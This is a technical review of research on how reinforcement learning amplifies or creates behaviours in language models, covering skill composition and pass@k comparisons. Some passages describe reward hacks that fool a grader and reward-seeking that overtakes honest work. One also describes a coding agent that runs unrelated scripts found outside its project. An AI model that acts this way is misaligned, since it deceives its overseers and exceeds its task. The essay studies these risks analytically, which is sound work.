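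The equation covers two of the rules in the table. If the behavior alone decides the reward, g equals 1/√(π(1 − π)) and grows as the behavior becomes rarer, which gives the GRPO rule. If the reward depends mostly on other things, g hardly changes with the behavior's frequency, and growth follows the plain-gradient rule. Under that rule, the same advantage raises the log-odds of a behavior at 50% about 25 times as fast as those of a behavior at 1%.

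Reflection estimated π and g from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning, and fitted κη once, on a single completed run. It then used a companion equation for the reward itself to predict gains on the reward's components across 318 training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the starting model's pass@k ceiling alone. So the starting model contained a good deal of information about how far training would take it, but predicting this well required measuring how much rewards varied within a group as well as what the model could already do.

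The 318 runs tested forecasts of reward, which is easier to predict than a particular habit. For habits, Reflection used the behavior equation to correctly forecast whether training would increase or suppress misbehaviors under different reward functions. It then changed the rewards to suppress unnecessary formatting and templated responses. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which also covers traits that earn no reward themselves.

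A few dozen groups contain perhaps several hundred attempts, so this method can't measure a behavior that appears once in a million. Reflection wanted its model to decline to answer when it didn't know a fact, which the starting model seldom did. Rather than wait for this behavior to emerge in training, Reflection first fine-tuned the model on examples in which two-thirds of the responses declined, then rewarded declining more than answering wrongly. It also kept only questions whose 16 sampled responses did not all earn the same reward.

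### Early leads

So far, the useful behavior has competed only with behaviors that fail. In July 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the result, published a toy model with three options, two of which are worth learning. Under plain policy gradient, each option's score changes by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If the two options worth learning earn the same reward, their advantages are always equal, so the score of the initially more common one rises more. This increases its lead, which makes the next update even more unequal. Geodesic proves that under the exact gradient, the ratio of the two options' probabilities keeps growing for as long as training continues.

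Suppose two equally good strategies start at 2% and 1% of attempts, and the other 97% fail. By the time training has cut failures to about 1%, the first strategy makes up about 97% of attempts and the second about 2%, so a two-to-one lead has become about 50 to one. If both strategies had grown by the same factor, as in the exact reweighting of Korbak and colleagues, the lead would have stayed at two to one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the updates to both strategies equally, so with exact averages it changes how fast the shares shift but not where they end up.

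When two equally rewarded options start out equally likely, chance determines which one becomes dominant. Geodesic simulated training with small groups and found that whichever good option was sampled more in the first few updates tended to take over. Smaller learning rates and larger groups made the outcomes vary less. Two runs from the same starting model can therefore end up with different habits that earn the same reward.

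A behavior that becomes common early can also delay one that earns more reward. In Geodesic's example, an honest attempt at a programming task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack that fools the grader always earns 1. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model learns to work honestly first. The hack then earns only 0.2 more than the usual behavior, rather than the 1 more it would earn if the model always failed. On the table's scale, a hack that starts at one in 1,000 would need about 5,000 updates to overtake constant failure, but about 25,000 to overtake honest work. A run that stopped before then would leave the hack rare, even though it earns more.

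This protection is temporary in the model. The exact gradient always reaches the option with the highest reward eventually, and Geodesic's simulated policies shifted toward the hack when training ran long enough. With small samples, some runs found the hack early, even from starting points where the exact gradient would still have favored honest work at that stage. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model published in March 2026, diverse training tasks can also make up for a low starting probability, so that reward-seeking, which means acting on what one believes the grader will score highly, begins very rare and still becomes dominant.

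Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. If two patterns of reasoning succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere, one helpful and one harmful, training increases the share of whichever was more common at the start. In the simulations, success rates during training were identical whatever the initial mixture, so they couldn't be used to tell which pattern had become dominant. Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove that the same happens in language models. They contain one task and three options with separate scores, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for many behaviors.

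### AlphaGo's move 37

People often cite a move in the board game Go as proof that reinforcement learning can go beyond human examples. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo faced the champion Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo's play on move 37 of the second game astonished commentators. Google DeepMind puts the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original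 network. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions from games the improved policy played against itself.

During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations rather than simply sampling a move from either policy. At each point in the search, it chose the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first was the move's estimated value, averaged over the continuations already examined. The second was a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability under a policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves look equally valuable and have probabilities of 30% and 0.01%, the search tries the first about 3,000 times before their bonuses are equal. To be played, an improbable move needs a value high enough to make up for its small bonus. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*,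 a blog post, explains move 37 in the same way.

Silver and colleagues used the policy trained to imitate people for P. It worked better in the search than the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. If the version that played Lee Sedol worked the same way, training had not made move 37 probable in the policy that guided the search. Reinforcement learning contributed through the value network, which had learned from games unlike those in the human record, and the network's values led the search to choose the move despite its low probability under P.

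The case is therefore evidence against the idea that a system first trained on human examples must keep to what people would probably do. It is weaker evidence that policy training alone can make a rare behavior dominant. Most language models write their answers without such a search, so the policy itself has to change. Training could sample a one-in-10,000 choice fairly often. If all 4,096 attempts in an update reached the same decision point, at least one would make that choice in about a third of updates. Recognizing the choice's value would be harder, since a single good move changes the final result only some of the time.

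## How separately learned skills combine into strategies the base model almost never produced

Suppose a coding agent has two independent habits, each of which appears in one run in 1,000: it looks for useful files outside its project folder, and it runs unfamiliar scripts to see what they do. Both occur in one run in a million. Some training tasks then reward searching widely, others reward trying out scripts, and each habit rises to 90% of runs. If the habits are still independent, both now occur in 81% of runs, although no task rewarded them together. Training has made each habit 900 times as likely and the combination 810,000 times as likely. Either habit may be harmless in the tasks that rewarded it, but an agent with both can find a script unrelated to its task and run it.

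The 81% figure hardly depends on the assumption that the two habits occur independently. If each habit is missing from 10% of runs, at least 80% of runs must contain both. The assumption matters much more at the start, when the share of runs containing both could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000.

Both habits become common much faster if each is rewarded on its own somewhere in training. If only the pair earned a reward, searching widely would help only in the one attempt in 1,000 where the model also tried out scripts, so its average advantage would be 1,000 times smaller. With plain policy gradient and the learning rate from the earlier comparison of update rules, both habits would need about 2.5 million updates to reach 50%, instead of about 5,060 if each were rewarded separately.

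Both habits must also carry over to tasks where the model could combine them. A model might search widely in 90% of the debugging tasks where training rewarded searching, but in only 10% of data-analysis tasks. If it tried out scripts just as rarely in data analysis, and independently of searching, it would do both in about 1% of data-analysis runs. Combining skills is harder still when one must produce something the other can use. Most experiments study this harder case, called composition, in which the model uses skills in sequence or nests one inside another.

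### How an update changes runs the model never sampled

If a policy were a table with a separate entry for every situation, reinforcing one run would teach the model nothing about situations outside that run. To learn to apply one of 25 functions to the result of another, the model would have to practice all 625 ordered pairs. To learn to chain three functions, it would have to practice another 15,625 combinations.

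A neural network has no separate entries. After a small update on a sampled trajectory x, the log-probability of any other trajectory y changes by about

Δ ln P(y) ≈ η · A · (∇ln P(x) · ∇ln P(y))

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of x, and ∇ln P lists how strongly a trajectory's log-probability responds to each network parameter. The dot product of the lists for x and y is positive if x and y depend on the parameters in similar ways. Reinforcing x then makes y more likely too, even if the model has never produced y. If the dot product is negative, reinforcing x makes y less likely.

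Practice with some pairs of functions can therefore strengthen a general procedure, such as working out the inner function first and passing its result to the outer one, that also applies to pairs the model has never tried. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since a network might memorize the pairs it practiced instead. But under the formula, a trajectory can gain a large weight even if it has never earned a reward.

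### Training on pairs and testing on longer chains

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn such a procedure. The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not have learned what the names meant in pretraining. The model first solved problems that each used only one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

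During reinforcement learning, the model practiced nested pairs of functions from one set, with a reward only for the correct final string. The tests used functions from a separate set. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. The model had never practiced nesting this deep, or any nesting of these particular functions, so it must have learned something general about nesting. By contrast, reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything deeper.

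The model's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After the model practiced on pairs of functions, none of its answers ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

Some of what the model learned from the string task also helped with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on the string task. Practice that included nested pairs of functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice with single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practiced nesting but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely at the puzzles.

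Amplification could explain these results. Given many attempts, the fine-tuned model could already solve many of the pairs, so reinforcement learning had complete solutions to reinforce from the start. With deeper nesting, however, extra attempts did not help the fine-tuned model catch up. On problems with five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led by 4 percentage points when each model had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024.

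Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar lasting gap on questions that require both remembering facts and reading them in the prompt. They invented biographies, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on some of the facts, and gave it others only in the prompt. A combined question might ask what the business partner of a publication's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the rest.

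One model was fine-tuned separately on two skills, recalling facts from memory and using facts given in the prompt. It then answered 35% of questions that required both skills when the chain of relations was familiar, and 24% when the chain included a relation absent from its training questions. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 of these combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy on both kinds of chain. Models that had practiced only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same training. Models fine-tuned on a modest number of combined questions started at a similar accuracy to the model taught both skills separately, but reinforcement learning improved them very little.

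The model fine-tuned on separate skills still did worse than the version that was then trained with reinforcement learning, even with 512 attempts per question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new strategies, but only in models that have first mastered the separate skills. However, those skills were already fairly complex, since each involved chains of two to five facts. The main new element was switching between memory and the prompt within one chain, and the model sometimes managed that before reinforcement learning began.

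### Why some models never start to combine their skills

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got the opposite result from Yuan and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting value, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. In composition problems, the answer to one part was an input to the next.

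Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier supervised examples included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but does not teach it from scratch.

Another of their experiments supports the amplification view even more directly. The supervised examples used two ways of reasoning, forward from the starting value and backward from the result, chosen at random for each problem. Within about 40 updates, reinforcement learning taught the model to use each where it worked best. Accuracy on problems longer than any in the supervised examples rose from 47% to 96%. Models whose supervised examples used only one way of reasoning did not develop the other, and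 they reached 58% with forward reasoning and 51% with backward reasoning.

Qu offers a way to reconcile these findings. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (so that 8 becomes 1). Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and the models earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct. After supervised training on the operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem.

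After 150 updates of reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That may mean only one complete solution in about 20,000 attempts, but it was enough to get training started. Qu also trained copies of the models on 100 or 300 supervised examples that mixed the two operations. The table shows the share of test attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

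| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models had every skill they needed from the start, but they produced complete solutions too rarely to earn rewards until they were trained on supervised examples. After training on 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 6% of its attempts, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

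This fits the other experiments fairly well. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs, and Cheng and colleagues' model answered about a quarter or more of the combined questions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to go from single parts straight to chains of at least three, so it may have produced hardly any proper chains. Guessing complicates this explanation, because the reward depended only on the final answer and there were just 11 possible answers, so random guessing would have earned a reward about 9% of the time. But reinforcing a lucky guess does little to teach a model to pass results from one part to the next.

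Qu's evidence is also limited. Only one of three models started without mixed examples and still learned, and Qu looked for the rare successes after seeing this result. Training was also short, at 150 updates. The Qwen models might have learned with more, since longer training recovered most of the rare tool switches in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles.

A model does not always need to master each skill separately. Qu trained some models on moving the first digit but never on adding three by itself. They saw adding three only within 300 mixed examples. Before reinforcement learning, these models almost always failed when asked only to add three, but reinforcement learning still raised their accuracy on the test problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. A model can therefore learn to use a skill in combination while seeming to lack it when tested separately, which counts against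 the strict prerequisite that Cheng and colleagues propose.

### Whether practice on the parts is enough

Separate rewards are often not enough for skills that feed into one another, although the two-habit example assumes they are. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on sequences of operations. The copy trained on single operations improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The copy trained on sequences became substantially more accurate on those mixed sequences, and did about as well on single operations as the copy trained on them directly.

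They explain the difference with a bound on how often a model fails at a whole sequence:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate when it practices single operations, and C measures how poorly that practice covers the situations that arise in the sequence. If practice includes all these situations in the same proportions as the sequence, C equals the number of steps. A model with a 1% error rate could then fail on up to 20% of 20-step sequences.

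C can be far larger when a situation is rare during practice but common in sequences. Suppose inserting an item into an empty list makes up 0.1% of practice but comes up in every sequence. C is then at least 1,000. A model that always fails in that situation and never elsewhere would score 99.9% during practice and 0% on sequences.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Yuan and colleagues' string functions to compare practice on single skills with practice on combinations. After learning from worked examples with three functions, their model solved 4.8% of unseen four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions and routing steps (which pass results from one function to another) raised this to 14.8%, while the same number of updates on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. In another experiment, they left a third of the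 functions out of reinforcement learning. Adding those functions back on their own did little for deeper problems, but adding them back inside combinations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Similarly, on the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), models that practiced two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because their training gave them no incentive to combine the skills.

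The experiments gave conflicting results on which supervised examples should come first. Kong and colleagues found that worked combinations helped models generalize more than examples of single functions did, while Cheng and colleagues got better results from examples of separate skills. The variety of the examples may explain the difference. Kong and colleagues generated ten solutions per problem and kept the correct ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues built their questions from a few templates. According to Kong and colleagues' theory, a model that sees only one standard solution to each problem can't easily separate the skills from the routine in which they appear.

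For skills that have to exchange results, then, 81% is probably too high. It may be about right for habits that only need to occur in the same run, such as checking one's work and keeping a list of remaining tasks, because neither depends on the other's output, but these experiments did not test that case. Combining file search with running scripts falls between the two cases, since the agent has to recognize that a file it found is a script worth running.

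### Shortcuts made of smaller steps

A skill can also grow out of a sequence of simpler steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, generated all the pretraining data for a small model, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. The data consisted of strings of letters that changed one step at a time according to fixed rules. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another might shorten "bc" to "a". The model could then turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", but the pretraining data never went from "bae" to "a" in one step.

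Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Solutions to harder problems did not fit within this limit when written in ordinary steps. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several steps into one. These shortcuts became more common from around update 5,000 and overtook ordinary steps at about update 12,500. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had used earlier.

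Training could begin because 60% of the problems were short enough to solve in ordinary steps. A strategy can emerge even though the base model never solves the problems that need it, because training on easier problems reinforces the skills that the strategy combines, and the improved model then attempts the harder ones.

The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so attempts that used invalid shortcuts could earn it too. GRPO kept these shortcuts rare, while fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts produced many more. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Fine-tuning on the successes trains the model to repeat the shortcut from the two that contain it. GRPO in effect compares how often the shortcut appears in successes (50%) and in failures (75%), and so makes it less likely.

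This may also help explain why repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions worked poorly for Yuan and colleagues. A model trained this way on the same nested pairs reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning.

The base model had to know short sequences of steps before reinforcement learning could compress them into shortcuts. When the steps that shorten a string seldom followed one another in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. Including more shortening steps did not help unless they came in sequence.

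Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for ordinary steps. The model it started from, which had learned those steps from examples, rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. Variable names changed from one circuit to the next, so the model could not have succeeded by memorizing particular strings.

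The trained model also used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required. It simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is valid because Y exclusive-or Y is always false, and it did so correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits. The generalization is modest, because the model may have tried this shortcut during reinforcement learning and the shortcut closely resembles those it had to learn.

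### How far the results carry over to ordinary tasks

The evidence from ordinary tasks is less direct because nobody can list all the skills a pretrained model has, or check that it never saw two of them together. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) studied four habits: checking results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the goal. According to Qu's summary, models without these habits gained less from the same reinforcement learning, and further pretraining on data rich in them made later gains much larger. Habits like these can combine with almost any other skill, so making them more common may help a model on many tasks.

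What a model learns just before reinforcement learning matters too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this with controlled tasks again in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Mid-training is a stage of training on selected data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Qu reports that they found gains from reinforcement learning depended strongly on whether the tasks lay near the limit of the model's existing abilities. They also found that using part of a fixed computing budget for mid-training could improve later generalization considerably.

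Developers can also reward combinations directly. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems with checkable answers into harder ones and uses these for reinforcement learning. Results from He and colleagues suggest why this could help. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, training on requests that needed one tool call did not prepare a model well for those that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both.

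Kong and colleagues looked for signs of recombination in existing models' solutions to 643 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which they treat as the version trained with reinforcement learning, combined neighboring steps in more varied ways than Qwen3-4B. They would expect this if reinforcement learning made the steps more reusable, but they compared two finished models, so other differences in training could also explain the result.

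The way skills fit together affects how well a model generalizes, even within a single kind of puzzle. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of models' solutions to Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. They mastered solutions that split the work evenly between parts before those that applied each operation to the result of the previous one, and some lopsided arrangements remained unreliable.

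Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with exact rules. Composition should often be easier to start on ordinary tasks. These usually have more than one route to a solution, and human text already contains many combinations of skills, so a base model is more likely to produce a complete solution at least occasionally. But that text also makes it harder to show that a combination is new, since a model that seldom combines two skills may have read thousands of documents that combine them.

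During long agent training, a model may pick up habits from thousands of different tasks, which makes combinations of habits hard to test. A developer could test 100 habits one at a time, but those habits form 4,950 possible pairs. The developer could not tell from the individual tests which habits occur together or what the agent does when they do.

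## What sampling the base model many times shows about new abilities

On ordinary tasks, pass@k comparisons between base models and their trained versions, especially those by Yue and colleagues, are the best evidence that reinforcement learning only amplifies behaviors the base model already has.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition mathematics problems. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On all six benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem. The base models caught up when given more attempts, usually tens or hundreds, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions in mathematics and science, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.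 With enough attempts, base models also overtook trained ones in programming and on questions about images.

The trained models solved hardly anything that the base models missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one range of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

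Longer training made the loss worse. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Updates | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
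| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The loss also depended somewhat on the algorithm. Pass@256 on new problems stayed at or slightly above the base model's level with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared.

Factual recall looks like an especially clear case of amplification, since practice at reasoning wouldn't teach a model an arbitrary fact it never read. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models had a large lead over their base models on three sets of factual questions with up to 64 attempts per question, but the lead narrowed as the number of attempts rose toward 256. The paper concludes that training mainly makes it easier for the model to retrieve facts it had already stored.

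### Perplexity and distillation

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability per token. A text whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. For two randomly chosen AIME problems, they collected 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained one. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity, similar to the base model's own most typical solutions. They conclude that the base model is very likely to produce such solutions itself.

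Perplexity is an average, however, so a low value can hide a few very improbable choices. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 each have a probability of 95% and ten decisive ones each have a probability of 1%. Its perplexity is only about 1.10, yet the base model would make all ten choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Adding 4,000 tokens of predictable explanation would lower the perplexity to 1.06 without making those choices any more likely. The perplexity result therefore doesn't show whether the base model would write the solution often or practically never.

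Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this to show that distillation can add reasoning patterns and that current RLVR does not. But R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the patterns it passed on came from its pretraining or its reinforcement learning.

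Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison between supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same starting model and the same set of problems. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt and fine-tuning solved 36%, but with 256 attempts DAPO solved 55% and fine-tuning solved 67%. The starting model solved 63% with 256 attempts, so DAPO reduced the share of problems it could solve within that limit, a loss that fine-tuning avoided.

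### Which part of the pretraining data grows

Even if reinforcement learning only amplifies existing behaviors, it matters which ones. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The data included three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format: short programs in TinyGSM, programs in another style in OpenMathInstruct1, and prose explanations in OpenMathInstruct2.

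After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, nearly all of a model's answers followed a single format. This change usually happened during the first pass through the problems, when accuracy also rose fastest. In most runs, the format that took over was the most accurate one at the start of training.

One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and it converged on TinyGSM during training. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with similar shares, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. The final format also depended on model size. When they pretrained a small and a large model on the same mixture of all three collections, the small model ended up writing TinyGSM programs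 and the large one ended up writing prose, which had been its rarest format.

These results support amplification, because every format came from pretraining. They also weaken the argument that conduct after training is predictable from the pretraining text. Zhao and colleagues had the complete pretraining data and measured each format's starting frequency and accuracy, but these measurements did not reliably predict which format would become dominant.

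Training changed more than the format. It used only grade-school problems for the larger models, but their first-try accuracy on competition problems rose by about 4 to 10 percentage points. The small model's pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty kept some answers in prose and prevented this drop, while first-try accuracy stayed similar.

### Problems gained and problems lost

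In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning. They argue that the crossing curves appear mainly in areas where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand a model's reasoning elsewhere. ProRL uses several measures to keep the model's attempts varied, and it periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a more recent version.

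Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared a ProRL model of 1.5 billion parameters with the model it started from. That model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the comparison measures only what further reinforcement learning added. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in science, programming, logic and factual recall. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions at least once. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly fits Liu and colleagues' argument, but losses exceeded gains there too.

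On a separate collection of generated puzzles, Wu and colleagues made up to 16,384 attempts per question. The results differed greatly from one puzzle to another:

| Puzzle | First try, starting model | First try, ProRL | Most attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
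| BoxNet (moving boxes) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph coloring, the model has to give each point a color so that no two connected points share one. With 20 points and two attempts, the starting model solved nothing and ProRL solved 98%, so someone who stopped there would probably have called the ability new. With 4,096 attempts, the difference shrank to 10 percentage points. On BoxNet, it was still about 15 percentage points after 16,384 attempts.

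Part of ProRL's lead on these puzzles may come from formatting answers correctly. ProRL had trained on the same kinds of puzzle, while the starting model often solved one but wrote the answer in a form the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before counting successes. They suggest the remaining gains could come from more reliable formatting or from combining operations the starting model could already perform separately.

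The losses are evidence against a literal version of the amplification view. If training only multiplied the probability of every correct solution by a common factor, as in Korbak and colleagues' formula, a model's chance of solving a problem could never fall. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could not fall at any k either. So when pass@256 falls, training has done something other than ideal reweighting by reward. Presumably it reinforced the few correct solutions it sampled and made others less likely, because all solutions share the same parameters.

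### Problems the starting model never solved

A falling total can hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why ordinary training tends to lower pass@256 whether or not the model learns anything new. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, a small increase in s raises pass@k by

k · (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

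times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when s is zero but less than one in a trillion when s is one in eight. A problem that the model solves once in a group of eight attempts therefore has practically no room left to improve on pass@256. GRPO still keeps updating on it until all eight attempts succeed, and those updates can make solutions to other problems rarer.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. They tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The starting model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training problems, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve. Pass@256 alone would show only the net loss of 114 problems.

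Some of the 70 newly solved problems must have been solved by luck. A problem with a success rate of one in 500 has about a 60% chance of no successes in 256 attempts, and could easily have one in the next 256 without any change in the model. If a problem has one success across two such batches, by chance alone that success is equally likely to fall in either. Five successes would all fall in the second batch by chance only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 problems, 27 had at least two successes but only 3 had five or more, so the evidence of real improvement is strong for only a few individual problems. The evidence for losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

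Chen and colleagues also trained a version that learned only from problems where all eight attempts had failed. Under GRPO, a model normally learns nothing from such groups, but this version was trained to make the failed attempts less likely. Its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks, which they read as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the starting model could already solve many of those problems given more attempts. By their calculation, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, but it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts.

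Still, the experiment shows that the fall in pass@256 depends on which problems training uses. Chen and colleagues developed a method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and ignores those it solves at least half the time. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53% to 63%, or three more problems out of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 47%. On the other three benchmarks, it kept pass@256 at or just above the starting level. First-try accuracy also rose on all four, though usually by less than with ordinary training.

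### Reinforcement learning at an earlier stage

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, and saved copies during training. They trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned others on worked solutions first.

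Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it could raise pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, though some runs failed to improve. In the fine-tuned copies, the worked solutions greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while raising pass@1. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model mostly refines the solutions it has already seen to the practice problems, and must find its own if it has seen none.

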